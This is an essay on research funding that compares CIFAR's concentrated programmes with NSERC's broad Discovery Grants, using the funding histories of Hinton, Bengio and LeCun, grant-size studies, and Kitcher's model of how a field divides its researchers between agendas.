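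Community is cheap, though, which weakens it as an argument for concentration. If a three-day meeting costs $3,000 a head, then three meetings a year for 25 people cost $225,000. A funder of small grants could pay for that with a tiny fraction of its budget, without cutting its grants. It could also open the meetings to anyone who works on the subject, whereas CIFAR's members join by invitation, and invitations tend to go to people the organisers already know. ISED found a high concentration of researchers at two of Canada's largest universities, and some interviewees said that CIFAR was not well known across Canadian institutions. Members of a closed group may also read each other's papers too kindly and miss faults that an outsider would see. Inviting people from other disciplines, as NCAP did, is a partial remedy.

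The best argument for concentration is that one expert deciding alone is more likely than a panel to fund a minority agenda. Suppose that one expert in five thinks well of an agenda. An expert picked at random would fund it 20 per cent of the time, but a panel of five deciding by majority would fund it only about 6 per cent of the time, because at least three members would have to like it. Panels amplify whatever most experts already believe, which helps when most experts are right but is very bad for a minority agenda.

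By the same arithmetic, a lone selector would still turn the agenda down four times out of five. Five independent selectors with separate budgets would give it a 67 per cent chance of at least one yes. So an unpopular agenda benefits mainly from having several selectors who disagree with one another, since a single powerful selector helps only if it happens to favour the agenda. The calculation doesn't apply to funders who consult the same advisers, because their decisions are not independent.

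One person interviewed for ISED's evaluation thought that CIFAR's niche was emerging areas where other funders struggle to find suitable reviewers. Silverman's decision is consistent with that view. He could ignore the consensus in computer science because he was outside the field. But independence from a consensus does not make anyone a better judge. Silverman was impressed by the group's ambition, persistence and respect for its leader, qualities that plenty of groups with hopeless ideas also have.

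A concentrated bet may be wrong, and a wrong bet ties up a lot of talented people at once. CIFAR's own record on AI is mixed. Its 1983 programme did much of its work in knowledge representation, which later lost ground to neural networks. The programme wasn't a mistake, since it also brought Hinton to Canada, but that benefit had little to do with the theme the Research Council had picked. NCAP is famous because it succeeded, so judging concentrated bets by NCAP alone leaves out the programmes that closed quietly.

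The remaining objection is that **those who are not chosen get nothing**. How much this matters depends on the size of the bet and on what other funding is available. NCAP's $1 million a year would have paid for about 29 average Discovery Grants in 2009, when 396 established researchers failed to renew theirs. Split among everyone who won a grant in 2025, it would have been about $470 each. A bet that small takes very little from everyone else, and a Canadian neural network researcher whom Hinton did not invite could still apply to NSERC. In a country with only a DARPA or an HHMI, that researcher would have had no other funder to apply to.

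## Which of the two kept neural network research going

People often credit Discovery Grants with sustaining Canada's neural network researchers when hardly anyone else believed in them. Hinton's funding record partly supports this, since NSERC funded him for more years than CIFAR did. But NSERC gave him several times the usual grant, he had many other funders, and when neural networks fell from favour in the late 1990s he was in London, where a charity funded his work.

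### Who paid Hinton

The fullest record is Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), which lists his posts and the grants he won up to 2013. Sums from before his move to Canada are presumably in US dollars, and later ones are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.

| Period | Post | NSERC individual grant | CIFAR | Other large sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1982 to June 1987 | Carnegie Mellon University | From May 1987 | None | System Development Foundation, $462,011 over three years; US Navy research office, $394,843 over two years (joint) |
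| July 1987 to June 1998 | University of Toronto | $36,000 a year, rising to $82,500 | Fellow | An Ontario research centre, a federal research network, Apple, DuPont |
| July 1998 to Sept 2001 | Gatsby unit, University College London | 1996 grant, due to run to March 2001 | None | Gatsby Foundation, £10 million for 1998 to 2008 |
| Oct 2001 to 2004 | University of Toronto | $121,000 a year from April 2002 | $10,000 to plan NCAP | Canada Research Chair, $200,000 a year; computing equipment, $487,714 |
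| 2004 to Dec 2013 | University of Toronto (half-time at Google from March 2013) | About $122,000 a year, $200,000 from April 2011 | Fellow; $500,000 a year for all of NCAP | The same chair; gifts from Google and Microsoft |
| Jan 2014 to March 2017 | Emeritus; half-time at Google | $200,000 a year, then $122,000 | Distinguished Fellow | Google |

NSERC says that Hinton received his first grant in 1986, when he was still in Pittsburgh, but Hinton dates it from 1 May 1987, two months before he took up his post in Toronto. He also gives 1987 in his slides *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, where he credits government-funded basic research from 1987 to 2017. If NSERC's timetable resembled today's, he would have applied in autumn 1986, which may be why NSERC gives that year. The funding seems to have started in May 1987.

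Hinton lists his early NSERC awards as "operating grants" and the later ones as "research grants", but they appear to be what NSERC now calls Discovery Grants. In 2010 he won an NSERC medal, which from April 2011 added $78,000 a year to his "discovery grant", raising it to $200,000. The Discovery Grant must therefore have been $122,000 before the increase, which is the amount of the "research grant" he already held.

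Of the two, only NSERC supported Hinton's research from April 2002 until CIFAR launched NCAP in 2004. CIFAR may also have been the only one supporting it from April 2006 to March 2007. Hinton describes his 2002 NSERC grant as lasting five years, but its total and its end date of March 2006 fit four, and the next one began in April 2007. In the other years between 1987 and 2014 he had both funders, except while he was in London, when he probably had neither. His 1996 NSERC grant had almost three years left when he moved there, but NSERC's present rules require a Canadian university post, so the payments may well have stopped.

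From 2002, Hinton's Discovery Grant was $121,000 a year, about four times the average across all fields, which was still only $29,818 in 2008. His annual grant had grown by 47 per cent since 1996, while neural networks were losing ground at conferences. NSERC's panels evidently thought highly of him, whatever they thought of his topic. By then he was a fellow of both the Royal Society in London and its Canadian counterpart, which probably helped. He is therefore a poor test of whether small grants keep a minority agenda alive. A little-known neural network researcher with a grant of $25,000 a year would be a much better test.

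The largest single sum in Hinton's funding record came from the Gatsby Foundation, a British charity, rather than from either Canadian funder. It gave £10 million over ten years for a new unit on computational neuroscience, the study of how brains process information, with Hinton as founding director. The foundation made this concentrated bet at about the time that fashion turned against neural networks. While in London, Hinton worked on contrastive divergence, a quick approximate way to train a network on unlabelled data, which he published in 2002. In a 2006 paper with Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, he used it to train deep networks one layer at a time. Osindero had finished his doctorate under Hinton in 2004 and Teh in 2003, so both probably did part of their training during the Gatsby years. Gatsby's money therefore contributed to the 2006 work, which some accounts credit only to Canadian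 funders.

### Who paid Bengio and LeCun

Bengio depended on Canadian public money earlier in his career than Hinton did. According to Bengio's *Main titles and distinctions*, NSERC scholarships supported his doctorate at McGill University and a postdoctoral year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. LeCun used hardly any Canadian public money. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun* lists a postdoctoral post at the University of Toronto before he joined Bell Labs in 1988, and he worked in the United States from then on.

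| Period | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 to 1993 | NSERC scholarships, 1988 to 1992; Bell Labs, 1992 to 1993 | University of Toronto; Bell Labs from 1988 |
| 1993 to 2003 | Université de Montréal; company contracts; Canada Research Chair from 2000 | AT&T until February 2002; NEC, a Japanese electronics company, until September 2003 |
| 2003 to 2012 | The same university and chair; CIFAR from 2004; NSERC industrial chair from 2005 | New York University; CIFAR; US government robotics money from December 2004 |

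Bengio's CV doesn't list the amounts of his ordinary NSERC grants, but he has explained how he paid for his research. In Taylor's (2018) interview, *Q&A with Yoshua Bengio*, he recalls that industry was very interested in neural networks in the 1990s and that the Canadian system encouraged researchers to work with companies. He took contracts and used some of the money to study long-term questions. He doubts that anyone expected this, and he blames the system for underfunding basic research. So his NSERC funding in those years was less than his group needed.

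Some of Bengio's later NSERC money also involved a company. He held an industrial chair that NSERC shared with the consulting firm CGI from 2005 to 2010, and then one with the video game company Ubisoft. These chairs were public money, but unlike a Discovery Grant, they required a company to want the research as well.

### Whom the researchers credit

Hinton has credited both NSERC and CIFAR at different times. On the day of his Nobel Prize in October 2024, he praised Canada for using its research money wisely. According to the University of Toronto's *In his words*, he named NSERC and said that all the advances in neural networks came from basic research driven by curiosity, not from "throwing money at applied problems". In press interviews in 2015 and 2019, he, Bengio and LeCun credited CIFAR. Bengio writes in his CV that CIFAR's NCAP programme funded the initial breakthrough in deep learning.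 Hinton's slides name NSERC and CIFAR together for a thirty-year period that includes his time in London.

Both funders gain from being part of this story. NSERC has named a prize after Hinton. CIFAR relies on governments and donors for funding. Its article on his Nobel Prize skips the six years when he was not a fellow, going from his fellowship in the early 1990s straight to the launch of NCAP in 2004. Bengio also had a stake, as co-director of NCAP and its successor from 2014 to 2025.

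Bengio's praise of NSERC in his interview with Taylor is probably the most trustworthy testimony, since CIFAR published the interview and Taylor was a CIFAR scholar. Bengio praises the freedom to depart from a proposal and contrasts it with company contracts, which exist to help the company.

Hinton's claim that everything came from curiosity-driven research is too strong. His grants include money from Apple for speech and handwriting recognition, from DuPont for predicting the structure of biological molecules, and from a Toronto brokerage for financial forecasting. NSERC also gave him "strategic grants", one of them to build software for simulating neural networks. Some of this money may have paid for basic research on the side, as similar funding did in Bengio's laboratory, but the funders wanted something useful.

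### What each one added

NSERC mainly paid for people and equipment. A grant of $121,000 a year could support perhaps five graduate students, and Hinton could put them on whatever seemed most promising. NSERC also funded researchers long before they had a reputation, as it did when it gave Bengio scholarships. CIFAR did not do this in the 1980s, because it chose people whom universities had already hired.

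CIFAR gave Hinton time for research in 1987, and from 2004 it kept the group in regular contact. Hinton lists two five-year awards of $2.5 million each for NCAP, a total of $5 million over the decade, which is half the figure in press accounts. CIFAR may have paid for meetings and staff separately, or the press figure may be too high. On Hinton's numbers, the whole programme cost about four times as much per year as his own Discovery Grant.

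The money paid for many meetings. Hinton lists one or two workshops in most years and a five-day summer school every year from 2005 to 2011. A May 2011 workshop in Toronto covered the use of graphics chips for machine learning. These chips were designed for video games, but they can do the arithmetic of neural networks many times faster than ordinary processors. Hinton's group trained its winning image recognition network on them the following year.

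However, the community had begun to form before NCAP. When Bengio arrived at his university in 1993, he was the only person there working on neural networks or any other kind of machine learning. He tells Taylor that he had quite a few remote conversations with Hinton over the next decade, and that they were very helpful for staying focused on what mattered. He also knew LeCun from Bell Labs, and the two had jointly organised an annual workshop since 1998, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that grew out of Bengio's laboratory. CIFAR made the contact more frequent and brought in neuroscientists and students.

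CIFAR's help is easiest to see in recruitment. Six of Hinton's students finished doctorates between 2002 and 2004, one between 2005 and 2008, and six between 2009 and 2012. Students finishing between 2005 and 2008 would mostly have started between about 2000 and 2004, and those finishing later would mostly have started after NCAP began. Hinton's basic NSERC grant hardly changed from 2002 to 2011, so a shortage of NSERC money can't easily explain the dip. But the numbers are small, and his move back from London and the excitement over the 2006 results would have had similar effects.

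### If one of them had not existed

Hinton would probably have kept going without NSERC. During his first period in Toronto, Ontario's Information Technology Research Center awarded him about $1 million, a little of it shared with a colleague. His basic NSERC grants from those years came to at most $872,000, even if NSERC paid the 1996 grant in full. NSERC's equipment and strategic grants added nearly $800,000, including one award that he shared with 17 other researchers. Without the NSERC money, he would have trained fewer people. But he had more funders than most professors ever do, and with his standing, he could probably have found another.

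Without NSERC, Bengio would have been in more trouble. He might have found another scholarship, but as a young professor he would have needed even more company contracts, which typically lasted one to three years. He regrets spreading his work across too many applications in the 1990s, and more contracts would have spread it further. CIFAR would have been a weak replacement for NSERC because its programmes rely on members having other grants to pay for their research.

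Without CIFAR, Hinton might never have come to Canada, since its fellowship was one of his reasons for moving, and he would then have had no Discovery Grants. In his case, the concentrated bet made the broad funding possible. But neural network research would not necessarily have died. At Carnegie Mellon he had money from the US Navy and the National Science Foundation, and his field was popular in the late 1980s. He would probably have done much the same work in another country, and the main loss would have been to Toronto.

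The case for CIFAR's second programme is that it made progress faster. By 2004 Hinton and Bengio had permanent jobs and federal research chairs and were in contact with each other, and LeCun had just moved to New York University. All three would very likely have stayed in the field anyway. But without the workshops and summer school, they would have trained fewer people, and new methods would have spread more slowly between groups. The breakthroughs in speech recognition in 2009 and image recognition in 2012 might have come a few years later, or from somebody else.

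Losing tenured posts would have done the most damage. NSERC and CIFAR both relied on universities to pay the professors, so without those posts neither could have supported Hinton or Bengio in anything like the same way. The Université de Montréal also gave Bengio time by asking him to teach two courses instead of three for his first seven years, and only one after he got his research chair.

Luck played a part in this protection. Bengio got his job in 1993, when neural networks were still popular, and became an associate professor in 1997, about a year before the field fell from favour. He told Taylor that new professors worry about publishing enough to get tenure and can slip into "survival mode". A researcher five years younger would have faced that pressure while reviewers were turning against the subject. So tenure mainly protects an agenda whose researchers won their posts while it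 was respectable. New York University did hire LeCun in 2003, close to the field's low point, but he was an established scientist who had already developed a commercially successful system.

LeCun's career shows that a company can take a university's place in funding research, but can also let that research lapse while keeping the scientist employed. He spent fifteen years in industrial laboratories, which paid for some of the best neural network research of the period. But AT&T split up in 1996, and LeCun became head of an image processing department. By 2000, as the news page on his website shows, he was promoting DjVu, a format for storing scanned documents that he had helped to invent. This work was useful, but it did not do much for neural networks.

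Across the three, the survival of neural network research in Canada depended most on university posts and next on a mix of grants, of which NSERC was the steadiest source. CIFAR brought Hinton to the country and probably sped up the revival. These conclusions are fairly secure for a few well-documented careers, but much less so for other researchers in the field, whose grants and job applications may have gone differently.

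### Limits of the neural network case

We are looking at this case because neural networks succeeded, which creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a method by its successes while overlooking its failures. Suppose there are 100 unpopular agendas and two of them are right. One funder gives a little to all 100. Another picks ten, which happen to include one of the two. Anyone who studies only the agenda that both supported will see that both funders backed a successful agenda.

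The first funder kept alive both agendas that proved right, but it also paid for 98 that failed. The second paid for only nine failures but missed one of the two that proved right. To compare NSERC and CIFAR in the same way, we would need to know how many unpopular agendas each supported and what became of them, and no such list seems to exist. Some promising agendas may also have died because neither funder backed them, and these are even harder to count.

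Hinton's advice to young researchers has the same problem. At his Nobel press conference, he told them not to give up on a belief until they understand why it is wrong. The advice served him well, but plenty of scientists have presumably followed it for their whole careers and turned out to be wrong.

The agenda also did not depend on Canada. Hinton worked in London for three years, LeCun was in New Jersey and New York, and Schmidhuber's group was in Switzerland. The US government also paid for some of the work. According to LeCun's website, it chose his team in December 2004 for a programme on robots that learn to navigate open ground. Neurotree's *Yann LeCun* page lists him as a likely recipient of a US grant, led from Stanford University from 2008 to 2014, for research on deep learning and the mammalian visual system. Neurotree matches grants to scientists by algorithm and can be wrong.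 Even if every Canadian group had closed in 1998, at least one competent group elsewhere would probably still have been training successors.

Funding researchers was not enough to bring neural networks back. Hinton concedes in his slides that other methods worked better in the 1990s on the modest amounts of data available. Deep networks did well from 2009, he writes, when they had a lot of data, a lot of computing power and a few technical tricks. Funders like NSERC and CIFAR could pay people to work on the tricks, but the data came largely from the growth of the internet, and the fast chips that supplied the computing power came largely from the video game market.

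The funders therefore needed lucky timing. Hinton became an emeritus professor in January 2014, little more than a year after his group's success in image recognition. If the data and chips had arrived ten years later, he would have retired with his main claim still unproven. Critics could then have cited the same decisions by NSERC and CIFAR as an example of funders not knowing when to stop.

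## What studies of grant size show

Most researchers who compare broad with concentrated funding ask whether a funder gets more papers and citations for its money from many small grants or from a few large ones. The results mostly favour smaller grants. But these researchers haven't measured whether agendas survive, which is harder to count, so their results are less direct evidence about minority agendas than supporters of small grants tend to assume.

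### The power law

Fortin and Currie start from a formula for how one researcher's scientific impact, *I*, depends on funding, *F*:

*I* = *aF*ᵇ

Impact might mean the number of papers the researcher publishes in four years. The constant *a* sets the general level, and the exponent *b* sets how strongly impact responds to money. If *b* is 1, doubling a grant doubles the impact. If *b* is 0.5, doubling the grant raises the impact by only 41 per cent. This is an example of diminishing returns, since each added dollar to the same researcher yields less than the one before. If *b* is above 1, perhaps because students and technicians in a big group help each other, doubling the grant more than doubles the impact.

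Suppose a funder splits a sum *F* between two similar researchers. Each has an impact of *a*(*F*/2)ᵇ, so their combined impact is 2¹⁻ᵇ times what one researcher would have with the whole sum. That is 41 per cent more if *b* is 0.5, the same if *b* is 1, and 29 per cent less if *b* is 1.5. A funder that wants the greatest total impact should make many small grants if *b* is below 1 and a few big ones if it is above 1.

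### What 374 Canadian grants show

To estimate *b*, Fortin and Currie looked up 374 researchers who won Discovery Grants in the 2002 competition: 126 in animal biology, 109 in chemistry and 139 in ecology and evolution. They added up each person's NSERC money over four years and compared it with the papers that the person published from 2003 to 2006. They measured impact in four ways, counting citations up to March 2012. "Highly cited" means roughly the top 5 per cent of papers in the discipline. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the power law becomes a straight line with slope *b*. These are the slopes they found, with an asterisk on those that they could not distinguish statistically from 1:

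| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84* | 0.39 |
| Citations to those papers | 0.76* | 1.14* | 0.73* |
| Citations to the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79* | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

All but one of the slopes were below 1. Funding also explained only 3 to 28 per cent of the difference between researchers, so two people with grants of the same size often had very different records.

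This variation gives small grants a second advantage. Fortin and Currie estimated that the best paper of a researcher with twice the average grant would get 58 per cent more citations than the best paper of a researcher with an average one. But the same money would pay for two average grants, and the better of two attempts usually beats a single attempt. (One die averages 3.5, while the higher of two dice averages about 4.5.) When they allowed for this, the better-funded researcher's best paper got 14 per cent fewer citations than the best paper from two researchers with half the money each. Two small grants also yielded 20 per cent more highly cited papers than one large grant.

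Fortin and Currie also found that researchers who held additional grants from Canada's health research council, which were typically much larger than NSERC's, did not have significantly greater impact than those without them. Researchers whose NSERC funding rose between 2002–05 and 2006–09 did not, on average, become more productive. A researcher's earlier impact was the best predictor of their later impact, regardless of changes in their grant.

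### Reasons to doubt the slopes

Five of the twelve slopes are marked with an asterisk, including all three for total citations. The estimates are imprecise, with around 120 researchers per discipline, so the asterisks do not show that returns are proportional. But a funder that cared only about total citations would have weak grounds for preferring either policy.

The slopes for numbers of papers also depend on the researchers with the smallest grants. Output seemed flat up to roughly $16,000 a year in chemistry and $25,000 in animal biology. When Fortin and Currie left out researchers below these points, which they had chosen by eye, the slope rose from 0.40 to 0.98 in animal biology and from 0.84 to 1.12 in chemistry. They maintain that many small grants are still better. But slopes this close to 1 suggest that once everyone had a basic grant, dividing the money differently would have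 made little difference to the number of papers in these two disciplines.

A more serious problem is that the study includes only people who won grants. The power law implies that a researcher with no grant produces nothing, but Canadian professors keep their salaries and can often publish something without one. Suppose a professor publishes six papers in four years with no grant, eight with $30,000 a year and ten with $60,000 a year. A funder that gives two such professors $30,000 each gets 16 papers. If it gives one of them $60,000 and the other nothing, it also gets 16, because the second professor still publishes six. A study of grant holders would count only ten papers in the second case, so splitting the money would wrongly appear to produce six more. The flat stretch at the bottom of Fortin and Currie's data suggests that something like this may be happening.

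Money from other sources could also distort the slopes. If a professor has $30,000 from NSERC and $30,000 from elsewhere, doubling the NSERC grant raises their total funding by only half. Even if papers rose exactly in proportion to total funding, the slope measured against NSERC money alone would be just under 0.6. The slope is this low because the other money stays the same while the NSERC grant grows. Fortin and Currie therefore go too far when they argue that unrecorded funding would change their conclusions only if people who did well at NSERC did badly elsewhere.

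NSERC's panels also tried to give more money to better researchers, who would probably have published more anyway. This makes the measured slopes too steep, so the true returns to large grants may be even lower than they appear. The finding about researchers whose funding rose avoids this problem by comparing people with themselves, but it is a weak test if most of the changes were small, as they usually were at renewal under the old system. With a slope of 0.4, a 10 per cent increase in funding would raise output by about 4 per cent, or less than half a paper for someone who publishes ten in four years, which is too little to detect among a few hundred researchers.

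Differences in the cost of research could bias the slopes the other way. *Small science for the win?* (2013), a blog post by a scientist who shares Fortin and Currie's unease about the trend towards fewer and bigger grants, argues that hard questions tend to need more money and yield fewer papers. A study that counts papers will therefore find diminishing returns even if the large grants are well spent. For example, the search for the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, was one of the most expensive experiments in physics and led to only a handful of papers about the discovery itself. The blogger puts the cost at $13.25 billion and points out that 3,000 separate small teams could not have found the particle with the same money.

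This objection applies only weakly to the Canadian data, because Fortin and Currie compared researchers within a discipline and NSERC took little account of costs when it set grant sizes. But it is a good reason not to apply their result to fields where some agendas need expensive equipment and others need only a few students.

### Larger samples and larger grants

Other studies have mostly found diminishing returns too. In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) examined 12,720 researchers in Quebec, about 34 times as many as Fortin and Currie. They compared funding from 1998 to 2012 with papers published from 2000 to 2013. Returns generally diminished for both the number of papers and their scientific impact, and the researchers with the most money did not stand out on either. The longer period makes it less likely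 that a few unusual years produced the result. But Quebec did not award funding at random either, so the larger sample does not show whether funding caused the difference.

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) is the broadest summary, covering 92 papers published up to early 2018. Most lean towards spreading money more widely, but 28 of the 92 are opinion pieces, blog posts and the like. Only 24 test how the amount of funding relates to research performance, and 19 of those look at grant size. In 17 of the 19, larger grants were associated with worse results, no clear difference, or gains that levelled off above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants were associated with better results, but did not check whether the gains levelled off.

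The count of 17 out of 19 is less decisive than it sounds, because the 17 studies differ a good deal. Danthi and colleagues compared two sets of American heart and lung research grants, with medians of US$1.87 million and US$1.03 million. The two sets had similar citation impact per million dollars spent. That is a *b* of about 1, which gives no reason to prefer either size, yet the study counts among the 17. Aagaard and colleagues also warn that much of the evidence comes from North America and from biomedicine.

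The grant size at which returns diminish varies widely. At one of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funders of medical research, Jeremy Berg found that extra money brought only modest gains once a laboratory had about US$250,000 to US$300,000, and that average output fell above about US$750,000. At another NIH institute, returns diminished only for grants above about US$4.5 million. These thresholds are many times the size of a Discovery Grant, so they provide no evidence that $30,000 a year is enough to sustain a group. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large.

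Their review also covers a study in which Langfeldt and colleagues followed 12 Scandinavian "centres of excellence", which are research groups with large, prestigious awards, from five years before the award to five years after. The award added more for less recognised groups than for those that were already distinguished. Twelve centres is a small sample, but the result makes sense, because a famous group can usually raise money elsewhere. If the result holds more widely, a concentrated bet on a competent group with few supporters would achieve more than the same bet on a famous one, though funders who select on past success tend to choose the famous group.

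### Long terms and tolerance of failure

The best-known evidence for concentrated funding comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of HHMI investigators with those of similar scientists funded by the NIH, whose grants had shorter review cycles and more specific plans. The HHMI investigators outperformed the NIH scientists.

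People often cite this result in support of funding people instead of projects, but the science blog Nintil calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true". Nintil also notes that HHMI funds a narrow elite, and that Azoulay himself is unsure how well the model would scale. Selection could explain part of the effect, because HHMI looks for people it expects to do exceptional work, and its selectors may notice promise that does not show up in a publication record. Some of its investigators would then have pulled ahead of colleagues with similar records even without its support.

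Even if HHMI's support caused the difference, grant size may not be the reason. HHMI investigators also had longer terms, more freedom to change direction and less to fear from a failed experiment, and the comparison can't separate these effects. Berg's figures suggest that money was not the main cause, because if large NIH laboratories gain little from extra funding, extra funding alone probably wouldn't transform the work of similar scientists at HHMI. Time, freedom and selection seem more likely causes, though this inference combines two very different studies.

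A funder could separate the effects of grant size and grant length by randomly assigning qualified applicants to receive either $50,000 or $100,000 a year, for either five or ten years, and comparing the four groups. Fortin and Currie similarly urge agencies to set up competing funding systems and see which works best.

If HHMI's advantage comes from the length of its grants, NSERC could get much of it by extending its own grants from five years to ten, without raising the annual amount. Researchers with a minority agenda would then face sceptical reviewers half as often, but there would be half as many openings each year for newcomers.

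### Do small grants support more topics?

Counting papers doesn't show whether they are all on the same subject. Madsen's doctoral dissertation, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (2021), examines this using about 65,000 grants made between 2005 and 2017 by seven British research councils and 15 Danish funders. (The two samples in his summary add up to slightly fewer, 59,820.) He identified the subject of each grant from the papers its holder published. To define the subjects, he used an algorithm that groups papers by which ones cite each other, which produced 864 broad topics and 3,999 narrower ones.

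Madsen found that a few researchers and a few topics received much of the money in both countries. The best-funded researchers worked mainly on the best-funded topics, and grant holders seldom moved to new subjects from one grant to the next. An earlier paper, *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (Madsen and Aagaard, 2020), found the same concentration among both researchers and topics in nearly 20,000 Danish grants. It isn't independent confirmation, because it also covers 15 major Danish funders over much the same period.

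The link between well-funded researchers and well-funded topics may be partly arithmetic. If someone wins £10 million to study a rare parasite, that grant alone makes the parasite a well-funded topic. Madsen also leaves open whether large grants draw people into popular subjects or popular subjects attract the people who win large grants. His data include no country that spreads its research money evenly, so they can't show that smaller grants would have supported a wider range of topics.

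Madsen's comparison of funders is more relevant to minority agendas. Private and public funders in Denmark tended to favour the same topics. Madsen suggests one possible reason: the most successful researchers draw on several funders at once. Having several funders helps an unpopular agenda only if they decide independently, so a country can have 15 funders and still offer such an agenda few real alternatives.

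Researchers who work on neglected subjects may also find it harder to stay funded. Madsen cites a finding by Stoeger and colleagues that scientists who worked on the least popular fifth of human genes were about 12 percentage points less likely to win further funding than those who worked on the most studied genes. A little-studied gene is different from a minority agenda, though, because experts may have no objection to studying it and may just not have got round to it.

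Competitive grants also make up only part of Denmark's national research budget, almost half, and universities receive most of the rest as a lump sum. A Danish professor could pursue an unfashionable idea for years on a university salary without appearing in Madsen's data, much as tenure kept Canadian neural network researchers in work.

### Japanese grants and emerging topics

Evidence from Japan points more clearly towards small grants. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, studied life science and medical grants that began between 1991 and 2013, after matching 182,810 grants to named researchers. They used PubMed, a database of medical papers that curators tag with standard subject terms. For each year, they classed the 5 per cent of terms whose use was growing fastest as emerging keywords. A keyword counted as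 highly successful if, ten years later, it appeared at least ten times as often and more than 100 times in total. "Apoptosis", a form of programmed cell death, was one such keyword from 1991, and research on it won a Nobel Prize in 2002.

Ohniwa and his colleagues then counted how many of these keywords appeared in each grant holder's papers in the six years after a grant began. People with larger grants generally used more of them, but doubling the money did not double the number. The total number of keywords rose in step with total spending for grants of up to 5 million yen per project (roughly US$45,000 at exchange rates of the time), and more slowly than spending for larger grants. The types of grant that scored best relative to their cost were small and did not go only to people with excellent records.

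The method favours small grants, however. To measure value for money, Ohniwa and his colleagues counted keywords, giving extra weight to highly successful ones, and divided the total by the cost of the grants. They did not subtract the keywords the researchers would have produced anyway. Suppose a scientist produces 50 emerging keywords every six years regardless of funding. A grant of 1 million yen would look ten times as effective as one of 10 million yen, although neither made any difference. They also counted only the lead researcher's papers, because they thought including other people's could bias the results, especially for larger grants, which tend to involve more researchers. But they divided by the cost of the whole grant, so large grants got no credit for work the rest of the team published without the lead researcher.

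These small grants had acceptance rates of 10 to 30 per cent, well below those for Discovery Grants, so they were not base funding either. The result is evidence for giving small grants to researchers without outstanding records, but not for funding most applicants.

A keyword also has to be rising fast to count as emerging, so the measure picks up agendas that are gaining support. A scientist who kept a declining subject alive for fifteen years would score nothing for it until the subject recovered. Applied to computer science in 2003, the same method would probably have counted "support vector machine" as an emerging keyword but not "neural network".

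### From papers to survival

Citations have a similar bias. Few researchers cite work on a minority agenda, so a funder that wanted only to maximise citations would have reason to drop such agendas. *Small science for the win?* likewise points out that a funder taking the Canadian results literally would stop funding pure mathematics and give the money to fields where researchers cite each other more.

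Waiting longer before counting citations would help only if the research had come back into favour by the time of the count. Fortin and Currie counted citations six to nine years after publication, which is longer than is usual in such studies. That would still have been too short for neural networks, because a 2007 count of citations to papers published in 1999 would have compared neural networks with rival methods when most of the field had lost interest in neural networks.

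Keeping out-of-favour research alive can also require grants that look wasteful when judged by output. Fortin and Currie found that researchers with grants from two councils had no more impact than those with one, and concluded that it is unproductive for Canada to let researchers hold both. That may be right for impact per dollar, but a second funder also protects researchers against losing the first. Neural network researchers in Canada relied on a mixture of sources when their field was out of favour. A study that measures output while both grants are running can't measure the value of that protection.

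The number of successors a group trains is the measure that matters most for survival, and the diminishing-returns case for small grants may not apply to it. Fortin and Currie did not count students, but they expect training to rise closely in line with funding, which would mean a *b* near 1. If a student costs $25,000 a year, $500,000 pays for 20 students whether the funder divides it among 20 professors or gives it to two. The division affects how many agendas those students learn and how many fellow students each has.

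Fortin and Currie argue that funding more people makes research more diverse, which makes it more likely that somebody is working on whatever turns out to matter. They compare this diversity to genetic diversity, which helps a species cope with an unpredictable future. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it, because their data don't include what anybody studied. Twenty professors with small grants might pursue twenty different agendas, but in machine learning in 2003, most of them might well have chosen support vector machines.

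## When breadth saves an agenda and when it does not

Small grants protect a minority agenda only if some of the recipients work on it. A funder that wants to keep agendas alive therefore has to consider how researchers divide themselves among agendas, as well as how many researchers it pays. Philosophers of science have used simple mathematical models of this division to help explain why a field should keep a few people on ideas that most of its members think are wrong, and why it often fails to.

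### Why a field should back an unlikely theory

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced that theory. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that the evidence tipped at noon on one day in 1787, from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against. If every chemist worked only on the better-supported theory, they would all have switched as soon as they heard, leaving nobody to find out whether the new verdict was a mistake. Kitcher calls such a community badly run, even though each chemist in it would have behaved reasonably.

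Kitcher thinks a field can need dissenters even when the evidence is lopsided. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no available force could move a continent, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing the theory of continental drift, which was eventually accepted. Joseph Priestley held on to phlogiston and was wrong, but Kitcher thinks it did chemistry no harm that a handful of people kept trying to save the old theory.

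To work out how many people should work on the less likely idea, Kitcher considers chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If *n* of them use a method, its chance of success is

*c*(1 − *e*⁻ʳⁿ)

Here *c* is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and *r* measures how quickly extra people bring it close to that ceiling. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can work. If there are *N* chemists and *r* is the same for both methods, the best number to put on the more promising one is

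*n* = *N*/2 + ln(*c*₁/*c*₂)/(2*r*)

Suppose there are 20 chemists, the ceilings are 60 and 30 per cent, and *r* is 0.2. The best split puts 12 chemists on the favourite and 8 on the second method, which gives a 79 per cent chance that somebody finds the structure. If all 20 used the favourite, the chance would be 59 per cent, because the last few people would add almost nothing. Even if the second method's ceiling were only 5 per cent, four of the 20 should work on it.

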